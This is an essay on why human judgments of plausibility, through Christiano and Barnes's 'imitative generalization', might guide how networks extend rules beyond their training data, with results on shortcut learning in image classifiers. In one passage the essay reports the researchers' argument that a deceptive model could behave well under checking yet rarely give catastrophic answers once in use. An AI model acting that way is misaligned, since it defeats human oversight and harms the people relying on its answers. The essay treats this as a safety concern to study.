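# Why a human prior should govern generalization beyond the training distribution

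## Why data alone do not decide how a rule extends to new cases

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and then have to handle cases the examples did not cover. Many rules usually agree on the examples but disagree on new cases, so some other factor has to determine which rule a system learns. In a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that factor is largely a by-product of how engineers build and train the network. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, two AI safety researchers, proposed using human judgments of plausibility instead, an approach called "learning the prior" or "imitative generalization".

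Suppose, as Barnes does in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, that every husky in a set of labelled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photos stand on grass. The rules "a husky is a big fluffy dog that resembles a wolf" and "a photo with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky" both fit the labelled photos. They give different answers for a husky on grass, and the labelled photos provide no reason to prefer either one.

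Bayesian probability theory has a vocabulary for this. Each rule is a hypothesis, a candidate account of what makes a photo a husky photo. A hypothesis's prior is how plausible it is before anyone has seen the data; most people would give the wolf-like dog a high prior and the white pixels a very low one. Its likelihood is how probable the labels would be if the hypothesis were true, and its posterior is how plausible it is once the labels are in. Writing D for the labelled photos, Bayes' rule connects the three:

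$$\frac{P(\text{dog rule}\mid D)}{P(\text{snow rule}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{dog rule})}{P(D\mid \text{snow rule})}\times\frac{P(\text{dog rule})}{P(\text{snow rule})}$$

Both rules assign the same probability to the labels, so the middle fraction equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A thousand more huskies on snow would not change them, but a husky on grass or a poodle on snow would.

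The training distribution is the source of the labelled photos. Photos picked at random from that source are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Huskies on grass come from elsewhere, and this kind of difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on is called a distribution shift. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method return one rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. A Bayesian states that bias openly, as a prior. A network does not list hypotheses with probabilities, but its design and training make it much more likely to learn some rules than others, and this tendency is its implicit prior. Barnes expects that this prior would not favour a rule based on the dog over one based on the snow.

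### Why a held-back test does not help

Engineers normally check a model by scoring it on a random part of the labelled data held back from training. The held-back huskies also stand on snow, so both rules classify them correctly and get the same score.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. It did well on new pictures drawn from the same distribution but dropped to random guessing once the researchers controlled for location, which showed that it had learned the location rule. A convolutional network, which handles a pattern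 in much the same way wherever it appears, could not have used that rule. The choice of architecture, seemingly an engineering matter, would therefore have changed what the network treated as a star.

Smaller choices, such as the starting value of a fitting procedure, can also affect how a model extrapolates. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many models with equally good i.i.d. scores. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. In the early weeks almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the average length of the illness. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with a five-day illness gives 0.3, and so does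 0.4 with a ten-day illness. In the simulation, settings that fitted the early counts identically forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value. The simulated data came from exactly the kind of model that the researchers fitted, so a bad model of epidemics did not cause the problem.

They found the same thing in full-sized image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run. On ordinary held-back photos the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its pixelated one. A larger network that had first trained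 on a much bigger collection averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photos, and the standard deviation across its copies fell to 0.8 points, still about nine times that of their ordinary scores. More data and a bigger network helped a good deal, which supports those who expect scale to solve the problem, but the held-back test still did not distinguish the copies.

Unlike in the husky example, data can also favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so a model that uses it scores better on i.i.d. photos than one that does not. The middle fraction in the formula above then favours the unwanted rule, and it grows with the number of examples until it outweighs any modest prior. A sensible prior helps only if one of the hypotheses it favours also explains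 the ink, such as "doctors mark the lesions they already suspect".

### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers raised this problem before machine learning researchers did. David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, and in 1954 Nelson Goodman asked which resemblance we should expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes his example. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future date *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

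Goodman argues that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language one starts from. If a language takes "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) as basic, its speakers must define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The two languages are exactly symmetric, so no feature of their grammar or meaning picks out the right predicates.

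Goodman's own answer depends on how people have used predicates in the past. People have projected "green" onto new cases many times and "grue" practically never, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicate. The same rule favors "wolf-like dog" over "white pixels at the bottom", because people have not sorted animals by the lower half of their photographs.

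Goodman's appeal to entrenched predicates is close to a proposal to let a human prior decide. Its weakness is that it describes which predicates people project without justifying the practice, though Goodman thinks no further justification is available. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that entrenchment does not solve Goodman's riddle of induction. Dorst (2014) objects in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. If Dorst is right, "use the human prior" is not yet a definite instruction, because past usage is itself a finite set of examples that people could extend in more than one way. Christiano and Barnes's practical way around this is to ask people about particular cases, which settles what people say but not whether they are right.

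### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical counterpart is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. His 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* concerns off-training-set error, the error on cases absent from the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, the first has the lower error on as many possible problems as the second does.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to show why data alone do not settle new cases. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not tasty. After someone tries six kinds, four labellings still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. Any prediction for those two is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two and entirely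 wrong under one, so every learner's error on them averages one half across the four labellings.

The averaging assumes that all labellings are equally likely. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) works out what a Bayesian with this prior would learn. With *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, there are *kⁿ* functions. After *m* observations, *kⁿ⁻ᵐ* of them remain, all equally probable. They split evenly over the label of any unseen input, so each label keeps probability 1/*k* however much data has been observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique that describes such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". They conclude that the theorem, read as a claim that all methods are equally good, has little force until someone justifies the uniform average.

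Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average over problems as a tool, not a picture of reality. He argues that a method does well to the degree that it is aligned with the problems the world presents, so an argument for the method has to include an argument about those problems. His test case is cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-back data, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. Practically no scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, yet the theorem gives no ground for preferring cross-validation without an assumption about the world, and Wolpert thinks nobody has ever stated that assumption formally. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he had similarly argued that anyone who fits a neural network to data by backpropagation, the standard training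 method, implicitly relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show a weaker result that doesn't depend on averaging. For every method that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. In the oatmeal case, whatever the learner predicts for the two untried bowls, both predictions could be wrong, and a rival that always gives the opposite answers would then be right about both. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, whether or not anybody chose it. A learner with no bias would have to leave every unseen case at fifty-fifty, so it would be useless for prediction.

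In reply, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems mostly produce data that a short computer program can generate, and that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights tended to generate simple sequences. This explains well why networks generalize at all, but it helps less with the husky, since "many white pixels at the bottom" is a very short rule for anything that takes in pixels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the general objection that a model's complexity depends on the language used to describe it, so choosing the language is already part of the bias, which is also Goodman's point about green and grue.

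Ordinary learning theory does not solve this problem either. Assumptions such as smoothness connect unseen cases to seen ones and give real guarantees, but *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) distinguishes the i.i.d. setting, where such assumptions resolve the no-free-lunch problem, from distribution shift. For distribution shift, the paper proves a limit on how often any selection rule that uses only in-distribution data, including cross-validation, picks the right one of two candidate processes. The limit becomes too weak to matter once the sample is large enough, but no sample of any size can distinguish two rules that agree on every case the training distribution can produce, as the dog rule and the snow rule do.

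None of this favours people over networks. A procedure that relies on human judgments also draws conclusions from data, and in some possible worlds it fails and a network succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do give the proposal a better account of what a learning method is. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions that somebody supplies, and that we can fairly ask only that a method do well given those assumptions. On this account, Christiano and Barnes want people to supply the assumptions deliberately.

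### The argument in six premises

Their case then comes to this:

1. The training data leave open how a rule extends beyond the training distribution.
2. In a neural network, the network's inductive bias then decides.
3. That bias differs from what people would endorse on reflection.
4. The difference matters for safety.
5. A human prior can take the place of the network's bias.
6. A human prior would do better.

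The results above strongly support premise 1, and premise 2 nearly follows from it, though the data may narrow the choice so much that the bias has little effect. The other four premises are separate claims. Someone could accept that networks extend rules in ways nobody would endorse and still think the human alternative is unworkable or worse.

"Imitative generalization: people choose the rule, networks copy their judgments" covers premise 5 and the procedure itself. "Classifiers that learned the background instead of the object" tests premises 2 and 3 on image models, and "How human is the prior of a network trained on human text?" tests premise 3 on language models, where it is much less secure. Premise 4 has two lines of support, covered in "Questions people cannot check: true answers or believable ones" and "The argument that the universal prior is malign". The second is the claim that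 very broad priors give weight to hypotheses containing agents who steer predictions for their own ends. "Whether the malign-prior argument applies to neural networks, and whether a human prior answers it" tests that claim and returns to premise 5. "How good human priors are" tests premise 6, and "What the case for a human prior supports" assesses the whole argument.

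## Imitative generalization: people choose the rule, networks copy their judgments

Premise 5 is that a human prior can replace a network's inductive bias. This requires a way to bring the human prior into training. Nobody can write down how plausible people find every possible rule, and no setting in a network's design gives it the human prior. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggested leaving the network's bias alone and having people extend rules to unfamiliar kinds of cases. The network copies their conclusions, so it never has to extend a rule to such cases itself.

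Christiano's example is forecasting. D is a set of questions about the last few years with known outcomes, and D* is a set of questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The ordinary method fits a network f to D and then runs f on D*. Depending on how f is fitted, it could be the network with the smallest weights, the one that training reaches most easily, or the one that works best when parts of it are randomly switched off, which engineers often do during training to make networks more robust. He objects that none of these tendencies comes close to matching what a person would believe after taking in all of D.

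### From one forecaster to a search over texts

If D and D* are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, machine learning is unnecessary. A person can read D, learn from it, and forecast each question in D*.

Suppose instead that D* has a million questions, but a person can still absorb D, or at least the small part of D that bears on each question. Christiano would pay people to forecast a random sample of D*, train f to predict their forecasts, and use f to forecast the rest. People now make the generalization from past to future. The network only has to generalize from the sample to the rest of D*, which is the i.i.d. setting, where networks are most reliable.

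The difficult case is a D with billions of examples when people have time for only a few pages. Something short has to stand in for D. Christiano uses a background text, Z, which people take as given while they forecast. It might contain a few explicit models for extending trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of many quantities. People make two kinds of judgment about it. They say how plausible Z is on its face, which gives Prior(Z), and they say how probable an answer *y* to a question *x* would be if everything in Z were true, which gives P(*y*|*x*, Z). The network f learns to predict the judgments of the latter kind, and a search looks for the text that makes this total as large as possible:

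$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z)$$

The left-hand term is larger for texts that people find more plausible, and the sum is larger for texts that would have led people to give higher probabilities to what happened. A person only has to consider one question at a time, because the computer adds up the results over the billions of examples. Christiano calls the winning text Z*. People then use Z* to forecast a random sample of D*, and a network learns to copy those forecasts, as before.

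The total comes from taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of the idea, gives the derivation. The posterior probability of Z is proportional to its prior times the probability of D given Z. If the examples are independent given Z, the probability of D given Z is a product with one factor for each example, and taking logarithms gives the sum above. Bayes' rule also divides by a constant, but it is the same for every Z, so it does not affect which Z has the highest total. Z* is therefore the text that people would think most probable if they could read all of D and update on it correctly.

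The independence assumption fails when Z leaves out a cause that the examples share. Suppose 50 of the questions in D concern house prices in 50 cities during a single crash. If Z omits the crash, it will do badly on all 50, and the sum will count one omission as 50 separate failures. Including the crash in Z fixes this, because the cities no longer share a hidden cause. Z has to include whatever the examples have in common, which is one reason it could become very long.

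### Barnes's procedure

Barnes worked the idea out for photographs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, published in 2021, and gave the scheme the name "imitative generalization". In this version Z is a set of instructions for labelling dogs. People find it hard to put an absolute probability on a page of instructions, so Barnes would show them two versions and ask which is more plausible, then convert the comparisons into scores. The procedure runs as follows:

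1. Labellers judge how plausible various instruction texts are, and a network learns to predict their judgments.
2. Labellers look at labelled photos from D alongside an instruction text and judge how probable each label is if the text is right. Another network learns to predict these judgments.
3. A search looks for the text with the highest total score, adding the predicted plausibility of the text to the predicted log probabilities of all the labels in D. As the search moves towards new kinds of text, labellers judge those too and both networks train again, so that neither has to score texts unlike any it has met.
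4. Labellers take the winning text, Z*, and judge photos picked at random from D*. A network learns to predict these judgments and labels the rest of D*.

Only the network from step 4 labels anything in D*. Barnes suggests that all the networks share weights in practice, since their tasks are so similar.

No network in these steps learns directly from the labels in D. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, asked what would stop f from learning facts about the world on its own, when Z is supposed to contain them. Christiano answered that f only predicts what a person would say given Z, so f gains nothing by storing facts about D. A fact can improve the score only if it goes into Z, where it changes what people say. If f were trained on the labels themselves, it could learn that snow means husky, regardless of the instructions in Z.

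Barnes expects this procedure to label D* correctly if the networks can learn the judgments and have plenty of i.i.d. examples. With weaker networks, the outcome depends on the abilities of both the people and the networks.

### The huskies in numbers

Barnes imagines labellers who know dogs but have never learned the breeds and have no guidebook. The two candidate texts are the dog rule and the snow rule, which give different labels to the huskies on grass in D*.

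Suppose the dog rule and the snow rule both give the label "husky" a probability of 0.95 on each photo of a husky on snow. For a husky on grass, the dog rule still gives 0.95, but the snow rule gives 0.05. Suppose also that the network's implicit prior favours the snow rule by 1,000 to 1, while people's prior favours the dog rule by 10,000 to 1.

Snow photos change neither set of odds, since each photo multiplies them by 0.95/0.95. In the objective, each one adds log 0.95, about −0.05, to the score of both texts. After 500 such photos, both scores have fallen by about 26 points, and the dog rule is still ahead by ln 10,000, about 9.2 points. But a labelled husky on grass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favour of the dog rule.

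| Labelled huskies on grass | Odds starting from the network's prior | Odds starting from the human prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for snow | 10,000 to 1 for the dog |
| 1 | 53 to 1 for snow | 190,000 to 1 for the dog |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 for snow | 3.6 million to 1 for the dog |
| 3 | 6.9 to 1 for the dog | 69 million to 1 for the dog |

It takes three photos of huskies on grass to overturn the network's preference. Barnes's case has no such photos, so the prior alone decides. The search returns the dog text, labellers read it and label a husky on grass "husky", and the network learns to do the same for similar photos.

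An obvious objection from the table is that collecting three labelled photos takes much less work than the whole procedure, so an engineer who suspected that snow was the problem would simply do that. Barnes concedes that the example is unrealistic in this way. In real life someone would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them look through D and make notes. The procedure becomes worthwhile only when D is too large or too complicated for that and nobody can get labels for D*. Questions about the coming years are like this, since nobody can get the answers today.

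The data can also outweigh the human prior. Suppose D contains poodles on snow with the label "husky". The snow rule gives each of these labels probability 0.95 and the dog rule gives 0.05, so four of them multiply the odds in favor of the snow rule by 19⁴, or about 130,000, and put it ahead by 13 to 1. This is the right result if "husky" in this collection means a snowy picture, but a serious problem if the four labels are mistakes.

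This matters more as D grows, and Barnes gave an awkward example when Daniel Filan interviewed her in 2021 for his AI safety podcast, AXRP. One candidate for Z is a text telling people to copy the output of a particular large neural network. That text would do very well on D, because the network does, and people who followed it on D* would be back to trusting the network's own generalization. Only a low prior for "just believe this network" can stop it from winning. But suppose the copying text beats the best readable one by 0.001 in log probability per example. Over a billion examples its lead is a million, while a human prior favoring the readable text by 10,000 to 1 offsets only 9.2 of that. The human prior therefore decides only between texts that fit D almost equally well, so people's sense of plausibility can count only if a readable text fits D nearly as well as the network does. "How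 good human priors are" examines this requirement.

### One best text or a spread of hypotheses

Christiano's objective, as written, seems to return a single result, Z*. It is disputed whether Z* is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable hypothesis. Christiano writes that Z stands for a full posterior, which spreads probability over many hypotheses. For example, it might spread probability evenly between 2 and 3 for R0, the number of people an early case of a disease infects on average. Barnes likewise told Filan that the search should find the best distribution, not a point estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds the texts ambiguous, because Christiano also describes Z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on the historical data. It also argues that every concrete description of the procedure so far really supports only a MAP estimate.

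In the husky example, a MAP estimate and a full posterior can give very different predictions. With the network's prior, the dog rule has a probability of about 27% after two huskies on grass. A MAP estimate ignores that rule and gives the next husky on grass a 5% chance of being a husky. A full posterior weights both rules by their probabilities and gives 29%. After three huskies on grass, the MAP estimate switches to 95%, while the full posterior gives 84%. With a prior as lopsided as the human one in this example, the two methods agree almost exactly. They would differ much more in forecasting, where several accounts of the past often remain plausible given the evidence and a planner needs to know that they disagree.

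Making Z a spread of hypotheses requires a different opening term. Christiano says that what he calls Prior(Z) is really a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Z pays a penalty for departing from what people believed beforehand, and earns points for predicting D. Writing *h* for a single hypothesis within Z, the standard form is:

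$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Z}\big[\log P(y\mid x,h)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Z\,\|\,\text{Prior})$$

𝔼 is the average over the hypotheses in Z, weighted by their probabilities. The Z that maximizes this total is exactly the Bayesian posterior, as Barnes claims for imitative generalization with a KL term.

The claim depends on how the labellers answer, though. Suppose 10 of 20 coin tosses land heads, and Z says that the coin lands heads either 95% of the time or 5% of the time, with even chances of each. Both hypotheses make the tosses about 16 million times less probable than a fair coin does, so a Bayesian who gave a fair coin substantial prior probability would reject them. But a person who judges one toss at a time, takes the whole of Z as given and reports one probability will say 50%. They would say the same for a fair coin, so the sum of the logarithms is the same for both. To get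 the Bayesian answer, people have to judge each toss under each hypothesis separately, which multiplies the number of questions they have to answer, and the computer has to average the logarithms. Christiano writes that P(*y*|*x*, Z) should itself reflect the uncertainty in Z, which sounds more like the single 50%. In its simplest form, then, the procedure only approximates a Bayesian update on D.

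### Does the generalization come "entirely from human beliefs"?

Christiano's main claim is that once people forecast a random sample of D*, the generalization comes "entirely from human beliefs" and not from the structure of the network. ESRogs, commenting on *Learning the prior*, wondered whether this only moves the problem back a step, since the network that predicts people's forecasts also has a strange implicit prior. Christiano replied that people can answer as many random questions from D* as they like, and that networks work fine when the training cases and the later cases come from the same distribution.

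He is right that this changes the value of a test. The held-back huskies in the previous section came from D, so they gave no information about grass. Here the held-back cases come from D*. If people check 3,000 random answers from the copying network and find no bad ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand of its answers are bad. This bound doesn't assume anything about the network's inductive bias. It does depend on people recognising bad answers, so the test measures whether the answers agree with people who hold Z*, not whether they are true.

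Another commenter, wangscarpet, objected to the word "entirely". Two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human answers, will almost certainly disagree on some new questions, and that disagreement has to come from the architectures. The objection is correct, and Christiano clarified elsewhere in the thread that he meant only generalization from one distribution to another. The network's bias still affects its answers, but only to questions the sample happens to miss. This probably matters much less, since the copies of ResNet-50 differed widely only on the pixelated photos, and for many purposes a few odd answers in a million would be acceptable.

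They would not be acceptable if a single odd answer could be catastrophic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher best known for forecasting AI progress, gave an example in the same thread. Suppose people answer N questions for training, and the network then answers 10N more from the same pool. Even if the network cannot tell which questions belong to training, it could still give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time.

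With 10,000 training questions and 100,000 later ones, that is a rate of one in 100,000. The people checking would probably see a perfect record, since the chance of no catastrophic answer during training is about 90%. The chance of at least one during use is about 63%. The test described above would have worked correctly, because the average quality is excellent. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo. He wrote that training on samples from the cases the model will actually meet ensures correct behaviour in the limit of infinite data, but that with finite data it can still produce a deceptive model that defects some percentage of the time. A deceptive model here is one that behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

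Both argued only that random sampling would not push a network away from such a policy, not that training would push it towards one. That is enough to show that the guarantee concerns averages. Christiano accepted this, but replied that the scheme had never been meant to deal with rare failures, and that "before you weren't even in the game". Without Z*, nobody could tell whether a given answer about D* was good or bad, so no technique for removing bad answers could start. Z* lets people judge any case they are shown.

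Christiano hopes to address the rare failures with a generalization of adversarial training, in which people or other programs search for inputs that make a network fail and then train it on them. In the husky case, a searcher could look for photos on which the network disagrees with labellers who have read Z*, such as huskies on sand or in the bath, and the labellers could then decide the label for each one. He describes this as reducing the original problem to "only a robustness problem". Engineers would have faced that problem anyway.

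How much progress that is depends on how hard the remaining problem is. Viktoria Malyasova asked whether an image classifier trained with Christiano's method, on a collection split at random into D and D*, would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give the wrong label. Christiano said it would, for the same reason as existing classifiers, which also copy human judgments. A network can agree with people on almost every ordinary photo and still reach its answers in a way that no person does. Careful sampling of D* will not reveal this, because photos designed to fool a network are very rare in a random sample.

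The i.i.d. condition is also harder to meet than it looks. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that real data do not come from a true abstract distribution, and that a model might learn to keep track of the date or to detect when nobody can modify it any longer. In forecasting, people can sample the questions that planners are asking now, but next year's questions do not exist yet, so they are not a random draw from this year's pool. Christiano acknowledges that the distribution will change between training and use, and treats this as a robustness problem. Asking people to answer a fresh random sample as new questions arrive would catch a slow drift in quality, but it would not prevent a single catastrophic answer given before anybody had checked it. The scheme works much better against a network that has merely learned the wrong rule, as in the white pixels example, because such a network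 errs on ordinary cases and a modest sample exposes it.

### Going beyond a few pages

Christiano thinks that a person with a few pages of notes would make worse forecasts than somebody who had spent years practising on D, and that a company would not use those forecasts if a network fitted directly to D did better. He therefore wants Z to be something like a whole library, which people would consult with the help of AI systems. He has two methods in mind. In debate, two copies of a model argue about what to predict for a question if everything in the library is true. Each quotes short passages, and a person judges the argument without reading the rest of the library. In amplification, a person breaks the question into smaller ones and passes them to models that have learned to answer as the person would.

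Barnes explained to Filan why debate, in turn, needs something like Z. For example, two debaters might disagree about a physics problem. One says that reasoning from energy conservation tends to work better for such problems, the other prefers to add up the forces, and each appeals only to experience with many past problems. The judge could settle the dispute by going through the training data, but doing so every time such a claim comes up is impractical. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and produces a text describing when each approach works, which debaters can quote in later debates.

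The models that help people read Z could reintroduce the original problem. Commenter jon_crescent pointed out that if such a helper were trained on D and then used on D*, its generalization across the shift would depend on its own inductive bias. Christiano proposed training separate helpers for D and D*, or one helper on both, so that no helper trained only on D is used on D*. This preserves the division of labour, but everyone building such a system would have to follow it at every stage.

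Imitative generalization faces considerable practical problems. A search over long texts has no gradient, the signal ordinary network training uses to adjust each weight, so Christiano and Barnes would have people propose and revise texts and train a model to imitate how they explore. It isn't clear what form Z should take, because a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. Barnes considers a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect, but a note that calls a snow detector a husky detector would fit D just as well, and the labellers would have to notice that nothing about ears or tails feeds into the detector. Reading even the relevant parts of a large Z for each question takes time, and judging the plausibility of the whole may be harder still. Finally, a search for plausible-looking text will also find passages that exploit errors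 in the network predicting people's judgments or weaknesses in the judgments themselves. Filan raised a similar worry about debate, that a strong system would find arguments that people wrongly find convincing, and Barnes agreed that it was a problem. She also told him that nobody had a version of imitative generalization that seemed as if it would work, although she thought the direction was right.

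## Classifiers that learned the background instead of the object

Such a difficult scheme is worth building only if networks extend rules badly enough when nobody steers them. Premise 2 says that when the data fit several rules, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and premise 3 says that this bias differs from what people would endorse on reflection. Image classifiers and game-playing agents are good test cases because anybody can look at a photo or a game level and see what went wrong. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than today's. None tested a current multimodal model, so they are evidence of how the problem arises, not of how common it is now.

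A wrong answer after a distribution shift does not by itself support premise 2, because the wrong rule is sometimes more accurate on the training data, as with the surgeons' ink marks. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from failures due to underspecification. If the data cause the failure, two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way.

### A classifier built to rely on snow

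Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. They picked the 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

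Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad husky-wolf classifier to test how people would judge it, so its failure is no evidence about ordinary training. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using.

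The students then saw the same photos with explanations from LIME, a method that hides patches of a photo, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple model to find which patches mattered. Afterward, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. The students presumably already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf, but more than half of them could not use that knowledge until they saw which rule the classifier followed.

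### When the data favour the wrong rule

The same researchers also trained a text classifier, not a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. They trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. The original did better on held-back posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, but the cleaned version did better on religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere, 69.0% against 57.3%.

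Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in medicine in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, using chest x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept x-rays from Indiana for an outside test. About 34% of Mount Sinai's x-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random x-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

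A network trained on both hospitals' x-rays scored 0.931 on new x-rays from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A network can raise its score on the combined set by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the x-ray and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 on that set. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the x-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

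To test whether networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which only the pneumonia rates differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new x-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
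| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The wider the gap in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, the better the network did on new x-rays from those hospitals, but its scores on x-rays from Indiana fell. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins of error, and the evidence that the internal score was inflated is stronger than the evidence that the model was damaged. With the natural rates, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725).

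These failures are mostly structural, so they support premise 2 only weakly. The hospital rule is also reasonable at Mount Sinai, where a third of the x-rays showed pneumonia. A doctor who knew that would use it there too, but not in Indiana.

### When the data favour the right rule

Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is a harder test of a network's bias. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training photos, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and only 56 photos show a waterbird on land. A rule based on the bird is always right, while a rule based on the background is right 95% of the time, so the bird rule fits the data better.

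Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photos and trained it on these. After 300 passes, it labelled every training photo correctly, including the 56 exceptions. They then tested it on new photos in four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training photos, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It must have fitted some of the 56 exceptions using details peculiar to each photo, since it did not learn a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

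They compared this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the network to do well on its worst group instead of on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, *g* is a group, P_g is the distribution that group's photos come from, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about a photo *x* with label *y*. People have to sort the training photos into groups first.

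| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Group DRO helps most when the network cannot fit every training photo. Once the network fits them all, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the method has little left to correct.

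The results for ordinary training also suggest that the network learned the background first. A rule based only on the background would average 95% and get every waterbird on land wrong. After one pass through the training data, the network was close to that rule, averaging 93.8% and scoring 6.7% in its worst group. It learned more about the birds later. Part of the early failure may be due to the small share of waterbirds, since they appear in fewer than a quarter of the training photos and a barely trained network may lean towards the more common answer.

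### When the data leave a tie

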